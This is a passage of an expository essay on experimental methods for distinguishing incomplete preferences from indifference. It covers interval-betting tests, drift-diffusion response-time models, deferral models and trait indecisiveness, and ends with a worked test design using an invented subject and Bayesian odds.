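At the end, the computer drew one question from one round for payment. If the question was one of the first two, the computer also drew a value of r. The subject played the lottery if r was above her upper bound and the bet if r was below her lower bound. If r was between the bounds, a fair random device chose the bet or the lottery. Reporting an interval therefore meant asking for a random choice at every value of r inside it.

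Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the left shape is larger should report 70 for left and 30 for right, then bet on left. The cautious bettor might report 40 for each and mix the two bets, but neither has a reason to report an interval instead of a single number for each shape.

Other people with complete preferences may like tossing between a bet and a known lottery, so they could report intervals. The experimenters wanted to allow for them too, and they assumed only that such a person has convex preferences and satisfies a weak form of transitivity. Even so, she cannot give just any answers. Suppose a subject reports the interval from 45 to 55 per cent for both bets, and then mixes them evenly. Halevy and colleagues use this case as their leading example, and their general result for the upper bounds rules it out as follows:

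1. At r = 55 per cent, she asks for a toss between the left bet and the lottery, although she could have the lottery for certain. If her preferences are complete, the toss must be at least as good to her as a 55 per cent chance of the prize.
2. For the same reason, a toss between the right bet and the lottery must be at least as good as a 55 per cent chance.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of these two tosses must also be at least as good as a 55 per cent chance.
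4. Half the time, this mixture gives her the lottery, which wins with a chance of 55 per cent. The other half, it gives her the left or right bet at random, which wins with a chance of 50 per cent whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance is 52.5 per cent.
5. So she would have to like a 52.5 per cent chance of $30 at least as much as a 55 per cent chance of $30, which nobody does.

The first two steps rely on completeness. If she has no ranking of the toss and the lottery, she can ask for the toss without judging it at least as good as the lottery, and the rest of the argument does not follow.

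For upper bounds u_L and u_R, the same reasoning gives the general condition

½ × [(u_L + u_R)/2 + ½] ≥ the smaller of u_L and u_R.

A second restriction links the intervals to the last question. Suppose a subject reports 60 to 70 for left and 30 to 50 for right. She meets the first condition, because 55 is more than 50. But her lower bound of 60 means she would take the left bet over a known 59 per cent chance, so she can't want an even mixture of left and right, which has only a 50 per cent chance of winning. Halevy and colleagues prove that anyone with a lower bound above 50 per cent must put more than three quarters of the odds on that bet.

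They also test a narrower class of complete preferences, which includes the common models of people who consider several probabilities possible. Under these preferences, the two upper bounds can add up to at most 100 per cent, but in the leading example they add up to 110 per cent.

### How often the answers fell outside the set

Subjects reported at least one interval in 41 per cent of rounds and two single numbers in the rest. When they reported an interval, their answers fitted the narrower class only 10 per cent of the time. The two upper bounds added up to 126 per cent on average. The broader class of complete, convex preferences fitted 57 per cent of the rounds with an interval.

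Subjects mixed the left and right bets in 63 per cent of all rounds. Halevy and colleagues divide these rounds by the explanation that fits:

| Explanation for mixing | Share of rounds with mixing |
|---|---|
| Indifference: both bets worth exactly 50 per cent | 32% |
| Complete, convex preferences | 38% |
| Neither, which they attribute to incomplete preferences | 30% |

They regard the 30 per cent as a lower bound, since the test can miss undecided people, but this holds only if mistakes do not account for much of it. Of all subjects, 73 per cent had at least one round in which they gave answers that no complete, convex preferences allow, and 42 per cent had three or more. Among the 90 who got at least four of five quiz questions right at the first attempt, the figures were 63 and 36 per cent, so confusion about the rules does not seem to be the main cause of such answers.

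When subjects reported an interval, 82 per cent of their answers met the restriction on upper bounds. Most failures came from the other restriction, because the intervals did not match the way subjects mixed the two bets. Someone who thinks the left shape is 70 per cent likely to be larger and gives it 70 per cent of the odds would fail this part of the test. Qiu notes that people and animals often choose options in proportion to how attractive they are. A subject with that habit might still have a definite belief about the shapes. Halevy and colleagues would probably answer that people fall back on such habits when they find a decision difficult, but we cannot tell from the test whether this is why a particular subject does it.

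Halevy and colleagues compare their results with a theory of incomplete preferences by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person prefers one bet to another only if it is better under every probability she considers possible. They also assume that she randomises when neither bet meets this condition. If she thinks there is a 40 to 70 per cent chance that left is larger, she should report 40 to 70 for left and 30 to 60 for right. The average of the four bounds should always be 50. It was between 49 and 51 in 51 per cent of the rounds with intervals. They warn that they did not design the experiment to test this theory, and a subject who centred both answers on 50 would fit it equally well.

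### Squares and rectangles

One comparison in the experiment keeps the difficulty of a judgment constant but changes its source. Each subject saw a pair of squares in one round and a pair of rectangles with almost the same two areas in another. Subjects needed to judge only one length for each square but had to combine two lengths for each rectangle.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds placed on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
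| Valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent | 50% | 18% |
| Reported at least one interval | 32% | 54% |
| No complete, convex preferences fit | 19% | 28% |

Subjects were about equally accurate on the two pairs, and the small difference is not statistically significant. But they often treated the bets as equal with the squares, and more often reported a range with the rectangles. If ranges only reflected an inability to see which shape was larger, they should have been about as common for both pairs. The result fits the idea that indifference and incompleteness are different states, and that incompleteness is more likely when people have several features to combine.

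The evidence is less clear on the strictest measure, the share of rounds that no complete, convex preferences fit. That share was already almost a fifth with squares, and it rose by only 9 percentage points with rectangles. Rectangles also lend themselves to arithmetic, so a subject may have given a range because she knew she could work out the answer with more effort, which would make her uncertainty tentative in Sen's sense.

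### Assumptions that deferral tests do not need

None of these procedures gives a subject a reason to wait for new information or a change of mood, but each requires its own assumptions about chance.

| Evidence for incompleteness | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Accepting a free toss in several rows | Undecided people toss instead of picking, and mixing with a known lottery has no appeal of its own |
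| Mixing in several rows but refusing to pay for it | Anyone with complete preferences who mixes gains enough to pay the smallest fee |
| Paying for a mixture | Undecided people settle conflicts cautiously, and nobody with complete preferences likes the mixture itself |
| Interval answers outside the permitted set | Complete preferences are convex, and subjects consider each question and each value of r separately |

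The last assumption matters because intervals cost money. Suppose a subject reports 45 to 55 instead of the single number 50. When r falls in that range, she gets the lottery half the time either way. But with the single number she gets it only when r is above 50, so the lottery she gets is better on average. A subject who thought about all values of r together would never report an interval, so Halevy and colleagues conclude that their figures may understate incompleteness. But this interval would cost her only about 4 cents even if the computer drew that question for payment, so the money did little to discourage intervals, including careless ones.

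Their test is also harder to apply to other choices than a deferral test. It works because exactly one of the two bets must win, which gives an even mixture a known value that a coin toss between two headsets or two jobs lacks. Experimenters who study tastes can still add a free coin toss to a ladder of small bonuses. Vera would accept the toss on one rung at most. Nora might accept it on several, but if she always picks when she cannot wait, her answers may look the same as Vera's.

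## What response times and a person's general indecisiveness add

Even on a ladder of bonuses with a free coin toss, Vera, who is indifferent today, may give the same answers as Nora, who has no ranking. Response time and trait indecisiveness might help tell them apart. Response time is how long someone takes to decide after seeing a menu. Trait indecisiveness is a person's general tendency to find decisions hard, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Both are easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data (2025)* points out that even when an experiment isn't about response times, researchers can recover them from its time stamps.

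### The drift-diffusion model

Much of the work on response times builds on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between x and y does not immediately know which she prefers. Reasons for each come to mind in an irregular stream, and she keeps a running total that rises with each reason for x and falls with each reason for y. She picks x when the total reaches an upper boundary and y when it reaches a lower one.

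Three numbers describe the process:

- **v, the drift**, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better option. It is larger when the options differ more in value, and zero if she is indifferent.
- **s, the noise**, is how much the total jumps around its average path.
- **a, the boundary**, is the distance from the starting point to either boundary. A cautious person sets it further away.

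If she starts halfway between the boundaries, then

chance of picking the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av/s²)),

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. As v shrinks to zero, the mean time approaches a²/s². Reading the menu and clicking add to this time. In the table, a and s are both 1, and time is in arbitrary units.

| Drift v | Chance of picking the better option | Mean time |
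|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 0 (indifferent) | Neither is better | 1 |

People therefore choose slowly when they are indifferent, even though they would lose nothing by picking at once. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that it takes longer to discover that one is indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. Outside economics, too, people commonly take longer to answer harder questions, even if they only have to say which of two numbers is larger.

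The row for v = 0.1 matters for the small-improvement test. Suppose Tom is indifferent between x and y, and adding a small bonus to x, which makes it x+, raises the drift from 0 to 0.1. He now strictly prefers x+ to y, but he picks it only 55 per cent of the time. An experimenter who sees him take y could easily conclude that the bonus made no difference and that x and y are unranked. She would need about 800 repetitions to have a good chance of telling 55 per cent from 50. Mean response times would help even less, because 0.997 and 1 are almost the same. If drift is proportional to the bonus, the bonus would have to be nearly fifteen times as large for Tom to take x+ 95 per cent of the time.

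The model cannot represent an unranked pair, because it gives every pair a drift, and a drift of zero means indifference. Nora's lack of a ranking could show up in at least two ways. Reasons about pay and reasons about free time might cancel out as she thinks, making her as slow as Tom. Or she might focus on pay on some days and free time on others, with a drift of 2 towards one job or the other. She would then split her choices evenly but take only 0.48 each time, less than half as long as Tom. So an unranked pair need not produce slow choices. An even split of fast choices would not prove that Nora has no ranking either, because someone whose complete preferences change from day to day would produce the same pattern.

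### What response times can support

Response times are most useful for finding out which option someone likes better when her choices vary, because choice frequencies alone can mislead. Suppose a diner's value for fish minus her value for steak is +1 on 60 per cent of evenings and −4 on the other 40 per cent. She orders fish more often, but on average steak is worth 1 more to her. We can detect this from her response times if she decides faster when the gap is larger. She might take four seconds to choose fish and only one to choose steak.

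Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a general test. Suppose a person picks x with probability p, which is more than one half. We can conclude that x is at least as good for her as y if, at every time t,

share of her y picks made by t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of her x picks made by t.

If p is 60 per cent, the multiplier is 1.5, so if 40 per cent of her x picks take two seconds or less, at most 60 per cent of her y picks may be that fast. The diner fails the test because all of her steak picks and none of her fish picks take one second or less. The test assumes that larger gaps in value lead to faster decisions, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise.

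Data from the basic drift-diffusion model always pass. According to *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data (2016)*, if the boundaries are equally far from the starting point, a person takes the same time on average whichever option she picks. A slow pick from a given pair is therefore no more likely to be a mistake than a fast one.

With one further assumption, that the noise is symmetric, times also allow comparisons between options that a person never chose between. The basic idea, due to Ian Krajbich and colleagues, is that if she picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then x must be closer to z in value than y is, so she prefers x to y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which times to compare when choices are noisy:

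1. Suppose she picks z over x 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, the momentary gap in value between z and x is below zero.
2. Because the noise is symmetric, the momentary gap is more than twice its average in another 20 per cent of cases.
3. These are her fastest picks of z, and they make up a quarter of all her picks of z. The time that separates this fastest quarter from the rest therefore belongs to a gap of exactly twice the average.
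4. If she picks z over y 75 per cent of the time, the same reasoning applies to the fastest third of her picks of z.
5. If the cut-off is three seconds for x and two seconds for y, the average gap between z and x is smaller, so she prefers x to y.

Comparing mean or median response times would not be reliable here. Other researchers, including Arkady Konovalov and Krajbich, use response times in models that assume a specific form for the errors. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* finds that response times improve predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later payments.

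All of this helps recover a ranking that the researcher assumes exists. Suppose Nora splits her choices evenly between A and B and takes equally long over each. She passes the test in both directions, so any model that gives each job a utility must give these two the same one, and the method would classify her as indifferent. In a classic 1951 experiment on gambles, Mosteller and Nogee similarly treated choices that split about evenly as a sign of indifference.

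An experimenter could learn more from response times by combining them with small improvements. If Tom picks x+ over x with a drift of 2, and drift depends only on the difference in value, he should pick x+ over y just as fast and just as often, 98 per cent of the time. Nora might still hesitate. But Tom's drift, like a person's threshold for noticing a difference, may depend on how alike the options are. If unlike options cut his drift to a quarter, he would pick x+ over y only 73 per cent of the time, with a response time of 0.92, almost as long as before the bonus.

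### Reasoning backwards from a slow choice

In 2015, Krajbich and his co-authors warned against "reverse inference", here meaning concluding from the speed of a choice what kind of thinking produced it. Some psychologists had taken fast choices as a sign of intuition and slow ones as a sign of deliberation. Krajbich and his co-authors showed that speed also depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. By changing the options, they could make selfish choices look faster or slower than generous ones.

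The same warning applies to reading a slow choice as a sign of incomplete preferences. Someone with a clear preference (v = 1) and a cautious boundary (a = 1.5) takes 1.36 units of time on average, while an indifferent person with a boundary of 1 takes 1. An experimenter who ranked subjects by speed would therefore wrongly suspect that the person with the clear preference had more trouble with the comparison.

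Comparing a person's time on one pair with her own time on other pairs partly solves this problem, as long as her caution stays the same. But pairs also differ in how long they take to read, whether they require arithmetic and how familiar the options are, so an experimenter should match the pairs on these features before comparing times. Even then, a longer time shows only that the decision was harder for her. She could be indifferent, have a weak preference or not rank the pair at all.

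### Deferral as running out of time

Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, explain deferral itself in terms of time. They build on an earlier proposal by Jessup and colleagues that people defer when they have not decided by a certain point. Their model works as follows:

1. The person attends to one feature of the options at a time, more often to features that are plentiful on the menu.
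2. She adds the value of that feature in each option to a running total for the option. The totals also fade over time, hold each other back and vary randomly.
3. She picks the first option whose total reaches a threshold, Q.
4. If none has reached Q by a time limit, T, she defers.

If we add a time limit of 1 to the drift-diffusion model from the table, a person with a drift of 2 is still undecided at the limit 7 per cent of the time. This rises to 25 per cent with a drift of 1, 34 per cent with a drift of 0.5 and 37 per cent with a drift of zero. So Tom would defer more often than Ida, although both have complete preferences. If people defer because they run out of time, deferral does not show that they have no ranking.

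A fee should weaken this objection, because someone who has to pay to defer would presumably think for longer before giving up. The model has no fee, but if Tom tripled his time limit, he would defer only about 3 per cent of the time. The objection is stronger for the headset experiments, where subjects rarely paid the fee.

A time limit could also explain why people who can defer choose more consistently. Suppose a subject with complete preferences faces equal numbers of easy pairs (v = 2) and hard pairs (v = 0.1). If she must always choose, she picks the better option 77 per cent of the time. With a time limit of 1, she defers more often on the hard pairs, and she picks the better option in 81 per cent of the choices she still makes.

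#### What the model predicts

Bhatia and Mullett show that their model reproduces eight earlier findings about deferral. For example, people defer more when two options are about equally good and less when both are very good. But some of the eight come from the older studies of conflict that the later set of 40 replications called into question, so reproducing them supports the model less now than it did in 2016.

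In one simulation, the options score (5, 5) and (10, 0) on two equally important features, so someone who adds the scores is indifferent. When the simulated person has to choose, she picks the balanced option 37 per cent of the time. When she can defer, she never picks it and defers 63 per cent of the time. The extreme option can reach the threshold early, while she happens to attend to its strong feature, but the balanced one needs longer. An experimenter who looked only at what she picks when she can defer would wrongly infer that she strictly prefers (10, 0).

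The model also makes the new prediction that people will defer most on the pairs that take them longest when they have to choose. Bhatia and Mullett tested this by having the same people choose with and without the option to defer, and their results confirmed it. According to Suzanne's (2016) summary on a University of Nottingham blog, the choices were between films, and people deferred more in all the cases where the model predicted slower decisions.

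The University of Pennsylvania's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* (2016) reports that someone who has not decided within about 3.5 seconds will probably not decide at all. That cannot be a general limit, because subjects in experiments with gift cards and gambles took longer on average and still made a choice. The finding also does not show that waiting causes deferral, since pairs that are hard to choose between could lead people both to take longer and to defer.

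We would also expect the link between slow forced choices and deferral if people hesitate over unranked pairs. Improving both options equally could help separate the two explanations. Under dominant choice, Nora would keep deferring, but in Bhatia and Mullett's model she should defer less because better options reach the threshold sooner. A drift-diffusion model in which only the difference between the options matters would also predict no change, so continued deferral would not by itself prove that her preferences are incomplete.

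### Times for indifference and incompleteness

Few experiments record response times separately for indifference and incomplete preferences. The clearest comparison, based on 501 subjects, comes from a 2022 draft of Nielsen and Rigotti's paper. The last column covers the same comparisons when those subjects had to state a preference.

| Answer when all four were available | Time for that answer | Time for the same comparisons under forced choice |
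|---|---|---|
| Ranked one gamble above the other | 8.82 seconds | 7.39 seconds |
| "Exactly the same" | 10.13 seconds | 6.81 seconds |
| "I don't know" | 10.95 seconds | 7.94 seconds |

Subjects were slowest when they reported incompleteness. But there is only weak evidence that they took longer to report incompleteness (p = 0.078) or indifference (p = 0.109) than a strict preference, and neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. Response times for incompleteness and indifference differed by only 0.8 seconds, and Nielsen and Rigotti do not report a test of that difference.

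The forced choices do not fit the drift-diffusion model well. Subjects were fastest on the pairs they had called exactly the same, although the model predicts that they would be slow on those. Perhaps someone who already knows that two gambles are equally good simply clicks on one. The differences in response time under forced choice are also not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

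Halevy and colleagues found a larger gap. The median subject spent 48.4 seconds on the pair of rectangles and 38.7 seconds on the pair of squares. The rectangles led to more ranges and the squares to more ties, so the gap might suggest that people take longer when their preferences are incomplete than when they are indifferent.

There are simpler explanations. Judging rectangles takes more work, and reporting a range means setting two different bounds with the sliders, which may take more adjustment than giving a single number.

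Halevy and colleagues also compared how long subjects spent on rounds whose answers complete preferences could and could not explain. The median time on the sliders was 42.5 seconds when the answers did not fit the narrower class of complete preferences and 31.0 seconds when they did. For the broader class, the medians were 39.6 and 34.6 seconds. The researchers use these times to argue that subjects were not rushing. The times support this modest claim, because we would expect the rounds that did not fit to be faster if careless clicking had caused them.

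In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, forced-choice subjects took 7.56 seconds on average to pick both of two options and 5.82 seconds to pick one. This could mean that indifference is slower than a strict preference, but he notes that an extra click would also take extra time. His figures for larger menus do not settle the matter:

| Options on the menu | Picked one | Picked two | Picked three | Picked four |
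|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.82 s | 7.56 s | | |
| Three | 7.31 s | 8.44 s | 8.88 s | |
| Four | 8.27 s | 10.06 s | 11.25 s | 13.13 s |

Each extra pick adds between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds, although the increase should be about constant if every click took the same time. But different people picked different numbers of options, so we cannot work out the time per click from the table. An experimenter could measure it by asking subjects to tick one or two boxes when there is nothing to decide. Even after subtracting that time, the 7.56 seconds would not measure indifference alone, because some people may have picked both options when they could not rank them.

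### Measuring trait indecisiveness

Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave the subjects in their headset experiment a questionnaire that the psychologists Veerle Germeijs and Paul De Boeck published in 2002. It has 11 statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision" and 11 that claim the opposite, such as "I find it easy to make decisions". Subjects rated each statement from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged the 22 answers and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning greater indecisiveness.

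Answers to the opposite statements count in reverse, so a subject who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale and does not look highly indecisive. Someone who gives 5 to the first example and 3 to the second scores 5/7 and 4/7, an average of 0.64.

Among subjects who could defer, the 54 who did so at least once had an average score of 0.435, and the 100 who never did averaged 0.360. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026) but small, about half a point on the original scale.

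Costa-Gomes and colleagues also estimated that going from the lowest possible score to the highest multiplies the odds of deferring at a menu by 5.6, but the 95 per cent range calculated from their standard error runs from 0.9 to 36. At the central estimate, a person whose score is 0.1 higher would defer at about 19 per cent of menus instead of 17. The score is therefore a poor predictor of whether any one person will defer.

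### Indecisive people under forced choice

The questionnaire is more informative about how people choose when they cannot defer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring third of subjects, whom they call decisive, with the highest-scoring third. The table shows how many in each group made fully consistent active choices.

| | Decisive | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70% (28 of 40) | 47% (23 of 49) |
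| Free choice | 72% (41 of 57) | 78% (38 of 49) |

Indecisive subjects were much less consistent than decisive ones when they had to choose, but not when they could defer. The gap in consistency between the two groups changes by 29 percentage points between the designs, with a standard error of about 13, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. The average Houtman-Maks scores show the same pattern. They were 1.10 for indecisive subjects and 0.43 for decisive ones under forced choice, and 0.53 and 0.52 under free choice.

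We would expect this if indecisive people have more unranked pairs and contradict themselves when they must choose from them. But indecisive subjects who can defer probably make fewer active choices. In the whole sample, adjusting for the smaller number of active choices removed most of the advantage of free choice. Making fewer choices could also explain part of the 78 per cent, but not the difference between the two forced-choice groups, because everyone in them made the same number of choices.

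The forced-choice result is also evidence against the idea that indecisive people are only more cautious. In the drift-diffusion model, more cautious people have a wider boundary, which makes them slower but also less likely to make mistakes. With a drift of 0.5, doubling the boundary raises the chance of picking the better option from 73 to 88 per cent. The indecisive subjects were less consistent, so they more likely had weaker preferences, noisier judgment or no ranking for some pairs, but we can't tell which from the score.

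### Why a trait cannot identify an unranked pair

Incompleteness concerns a particular pair of options, while a score on an indecisiveness questionnaire describes how a person usually decides. Tom may agonise over every choice, yet conclude that jobs A and B are equally good. Nora may have no ranking of A and B, yet think of herself as decisive because she always takes the first job that comes to mind. Tom would score as more indecisive even though Nora is the one with incomplete preferences.

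A high score can have causes other than incomplete preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that psychologists trace indecisiveness to a lack of information, difficulty valuing options and uncertainty about outcomes, and find that indecisive people look for more information before they choose. Vera, who has complete preferences but expects to learn more about her tastes, might therefore score as high as Nora.

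Subjects filled in the indecisiveness questionnaire at the end of the session, so someone who had just deferred at a dozen menus may have rated herself as more indecisive because of it. An experimenter could avoid this by giving the questionnaire a few days before the choices.

If the score identifies people with incomplete preferences, it should be higher among subjects whose decisions fit dominant choice. In the headset experiments, it averaged 0.42 among the 45 subjects for whom dominant choice was the best-fitting model, and 0.37 among the 109 for whom utility maximisation was. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.126).

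The indecisiveness score is more useful for checking whether two groups differ because one has more indecisive people. For a single subject, comparing her own decisions is more informative. The headset subject who took v from {v, w, y} but deferred from {v, z} had the same score at both menus, so her general indecisiveness cannot by itself explain why she deferred at only one of them.

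## A complete test, worked through with numbers

A subject's decisions on other menus are the best guide to why she deferred on one, so testing a single pair requires several menus built around it. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a subject is indifferent between a concert ticket (x) and a restaurant voucher (y), or has no ranking of the two. The subjects and results below are invented.

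### The menus

Each menu includes the answer "I'm not choosing now", except in the third row.

| Menu | Showings | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| x and y, with a €1 fee for deferring | 4 | A forced pick that hides a missing ranking |
| x plus €0.50, €1, €2, €4 or €8, against y | 10 (two per amount) | Mistaking a tie or a weak preference for a missing ranking |
| The same improved pairs, without the option to defer | 10 | Mistaking taste uncertainty for a missing ranking |
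| x alone and y alone | 4 (two each) | Deferral because she dislikes the options or misread the rules |
| Five pairs of near-identical options | 20 (four per pair) | Deferral by mistake, or from a liking for open choices |
| Five pairs with an obvious winner | 10 (two per pair) | Careless or habitual deferral |

A near-identical pair might be two €20 vouchers for the same bookshop, one on blue card and one on green. A pair with an obvious winner could be a €20 bookshop voucher and a €10 one. Neither pair uses x or y, so a subject who dislikes concerts and restaurants can still pass both controls.

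The experimenter should mix the menus instead of following the table's order, keep the four showings of the target pair well apart, and leave the single options until late. Spacing matters because people remember hard menus. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, report that in the first 15 decisions of their experiment, deferring took about as long as picking (21.6 and 20.6 seconds). In the last 15, which repeated the same menus, deferring took 5.6 seconds and picking 8.2. They conclude that subjects learn which menus are hard for them and then defer quickly. A subject may therefore defer on the fourth showing of a pair because they remember deferring on the first.

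### Settings to fix before seeing any data

**Payment.** The computer draws one of the 58 decisions for each subject, and she receives what she chose in it. If she deferred that decision, she makes her pick at the end of the session and loses €1 of her cash payment. She learns nothing new about the options before then. Subjects cannot change earlier picks, so they gain nothing by picking an option as a placeholder. The menus leave out the answer "either is fine" because an undecided subject could use it to avoid the fee.

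**The fee.** Because one decision in 58 is drawn, a €1 fee costs a subject less than 2 cents per deferral on average. Suppose that deferring saves her 15 seconds and she values her time at €12 an hour. She gains 5 cents, so the fee would have to exceed €2.90 to outweigh the time saved, and a fee that high would also stop many undecided subjects from deferring. It is better to remove the reward for speed. Dohmen and Gerasimou told subjects at the start that nobody could collect their payment and leave in the first 60 minutes. The experimenter can then pilot several fees on the near-identical pairs with other subjects, and adopt the lowest fee above which deferral on those pairs stops falling.

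**Repetitions.** Suppose an undecided subject defers half the time and an indifferent one defers 5 per cent of the time by mistake. Each deferral on the target pair then multiplies the odds of incompleteness by 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05), and each pick multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.5 ÷ 0.95). Two deferrals in four showings give odds of 28 to 1, and one gives only 1.5 to 1. If the experimenter requires at least 20 to 1, four showings will be enough for 69 per cent of undecided subjects. Eight showings would raise this to 86 per cent but would also give subjects more chances to repeat a remembered answer.

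**Exclusions.** A good rule is to give no verdict on a subject who defers at two or more of the four single-option showings, or at three or more of the ten with an obvious winner. With a 5 per cent error rate, each limit would wrongly catch only about 1 per cent of careful subjects. Dropping anyone who defers on any control menu would be too strict, because 71 per cent of careful subjects would slip at least once in the 24 showings of single options and near-identical pairs. To catch random clicking, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choosers on the menus where each subject had picked an option. They excluded a subject if at least 2.5 per cent of these simulated choosers were as consistent as she was, or more so. In this test, someone who picks at random would take the worse option about half the time when there is an obvious winner.

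Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled each subject's five decisions at a menu and recorded a deferral only if the subject deferred all five times. By that rule, only 22 of their 308 subjects deferred at any menu, although 82 deferred at least once. The rule suits a search for indifference, but it would count a subject who deferred three times and took x once as simply choosing x. An experimenter who chose the rule after seeing the data could get either result.

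A public registration protects against this only if it is made before the data are collected. Feldman and Zhou registered their design on 29 September 2022, the last of the three days they list for the experiment.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | x and y | x improved, may defer | x improved, must choose | x or y alone | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for y | Takes y | Takes y until the bonus outweighs her preference | The same | Takes it | Picks |
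| Indifference | Takes either | Takes x at any bonus she notices | The same | Takes it | Picks |
| Incompleteness | Often defers | Defers until x is good enough to beat y | May take either until then | Takes it | Picks |
| Taste uncertainty, with x and y equal today | Often defers | Defers until the bonus outweighs what she hopes to learn | Takes x at any bonus she notices | Takes it | Picks |
| Undesirable options | Defers | Defers until x is good enough | Depends on how she ranks them | Defers | Picks |
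| Habitual deferral | Defers | Defers | Depends on how she ranks them | Defers | Defers |

The incompleteness row assumes that she follows dominant choice at least some of the time. If she never does, the missing ranking can be detected only from the menus where she must choose. The rows for incompleteness and undesirable options draw on Gerasimou's models. His overload model has no row because no menu here contains more than two options.

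As in the headset experiments, disliking the options gives her no financial reason to defer, but she may do so anyway.

### Mira's results

Mira, the first invented subject, gives these answers:

| Menu | Mira's decisions |
|---|---|
| x and y | Deferred 3 times in 4, took x once |
| x improved, may defer | Deferred 5 times in 10: twice at €0.50, twice at €1, once at €2. Otherwise took x |
| x improved, must choose | Took y 3 times in 10: once each at €0.50, €1 and €2 |
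| x or y alone | Never deferred |
| Near-identical pairs | Deferred once in 20 |
| Obvious winner | Never deferred, always took the better option |

If p is the chance that she defers at each showing of the target pair, then

chance of 3 deferrals in 4 = 4 × p³ × (1 − p).

The factor of 4 is needed because her one pick could have come at any of the four showings. Under incompleteness, with p = 0.5, the chance of this result is 0.25. Under indifference, with p = 0.05, the rate at which she deferred on near-identical pairs, it is 0.000475. The result is therefore about 526 times as likely under incompleteness as under indifference.

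The same calculation with other explanations gives:

| Explanation | Assumed chance of deferring | Chance of 3 in 4 | Odds for incompleteness against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | 50% | 25% | |
| Indifference or strict preference, with 5% errors | 5% | 0.0475% | 526 to 1 |
| Indifference or strict preference, with 25% errors | 25% | 4.7% | 5.3 to 1 |
| Taste uncertainty | 50% | 25% | 1 to 1 |
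| Habitual deferral | 50% | 25% | 1 to 1 |

The controls can rule out deferring by habit, which the target pair cannot do alone. Someone who defers half the time on every menu would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of deferring no more than once in the 20 showings of near-identical options.

The odds of 526 to 1 measure how much better a missing ranking explains the test results than a tie does. To get the odds that Mira has no ranking, the experimenter multiplies this figure by the odds she would have given a missing ranking over a tie before the test. If she thought a tie between the ticket and the voucher was ten times as likely as a missing ranking, the result is about 53 to 1. If she thought a tie was less likely, because exact ties between such different goods are rare, the result is higher than 526 to 1.

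### How much depends on the assumed rates

The 50 per cent deferral rate for an undecided subject is a guess. Such a subject would always defer if they followed dominant choice without error, and never if they followed undominated choice. Averages from experiments are a poor substitute for the guess. On the pair with the most deferrals in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, subjects deferred 192 times in 1,540 showings, or 12.5 per cent. But 20 of the 308 subjects deferred all five times and account for 100 of those deferrals, so the average doesn't describe either them or the other subjects.

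The table shows how the odds for Mira's three deferrals change with this guess.

| Assumed deferral rate if undecided | Odds with 5% errors | Odds with 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 14 to 1 | 7 to 1 for indifference |
| 25% | 99 to 1 | Even |
| 50% | 526 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 95% | 361 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

With a 5 per cent error rate, the result favours incompleteness under any plausible guess, though not always by at least 20 to 1. With a 25 per cent error rate, whether it favours incompleteness depends on the guess.

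The calculation also treats the four showings as independent. If Mira decided once to defer and then repeated that answer from memory, her three deferrals provide little more evidence than a single deferral, which gives odds of 10 to 1.

### When the control shows more errors

Suppose Mira had deferred at 5 of the 20 near-identical showings instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Her estimated error rate would be 25 per cent. Each deferral on the target pair would then only double the odds of incompleteness, and each pick would multiply them by two thirds. Her three deferrals and one pick would give 2 × 2 × 2 × ⅔, or about 5.3 to 1. Even four deferrals in four would give only 16 to 1, so no result on the target pair could reach the experimenter's threshold of 20 to 1. Among 100 indifferent subjects with this error rate, about five would defer on the target pair at least three times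 in four.

Twenty showings also leave the error rate uncertain. Mira could easily defer once in 20 showings if her true rate were 2 per cent or 12 per cent, and the higher rates make her three deferrals on the target pair much easier to explain as mistakes. The experimenter can allow for this by averaging over every possible error rate, giving more weight to those that fit the control results better. If she starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the odds fall to about 40 to 1 (from 526 to 1) in the original case, and to about 3.5 to 1 (from 5.3 to 1) in the case with five control deferrals. I would report these lower figures. By the same method, two deferrals on the target pair would give only 7.5 to 1, so an experimenter who plans to average should allow for more showings than in the earlier calculation. She could also narrow the range of likely error rates by using the control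 results of all her subjects.

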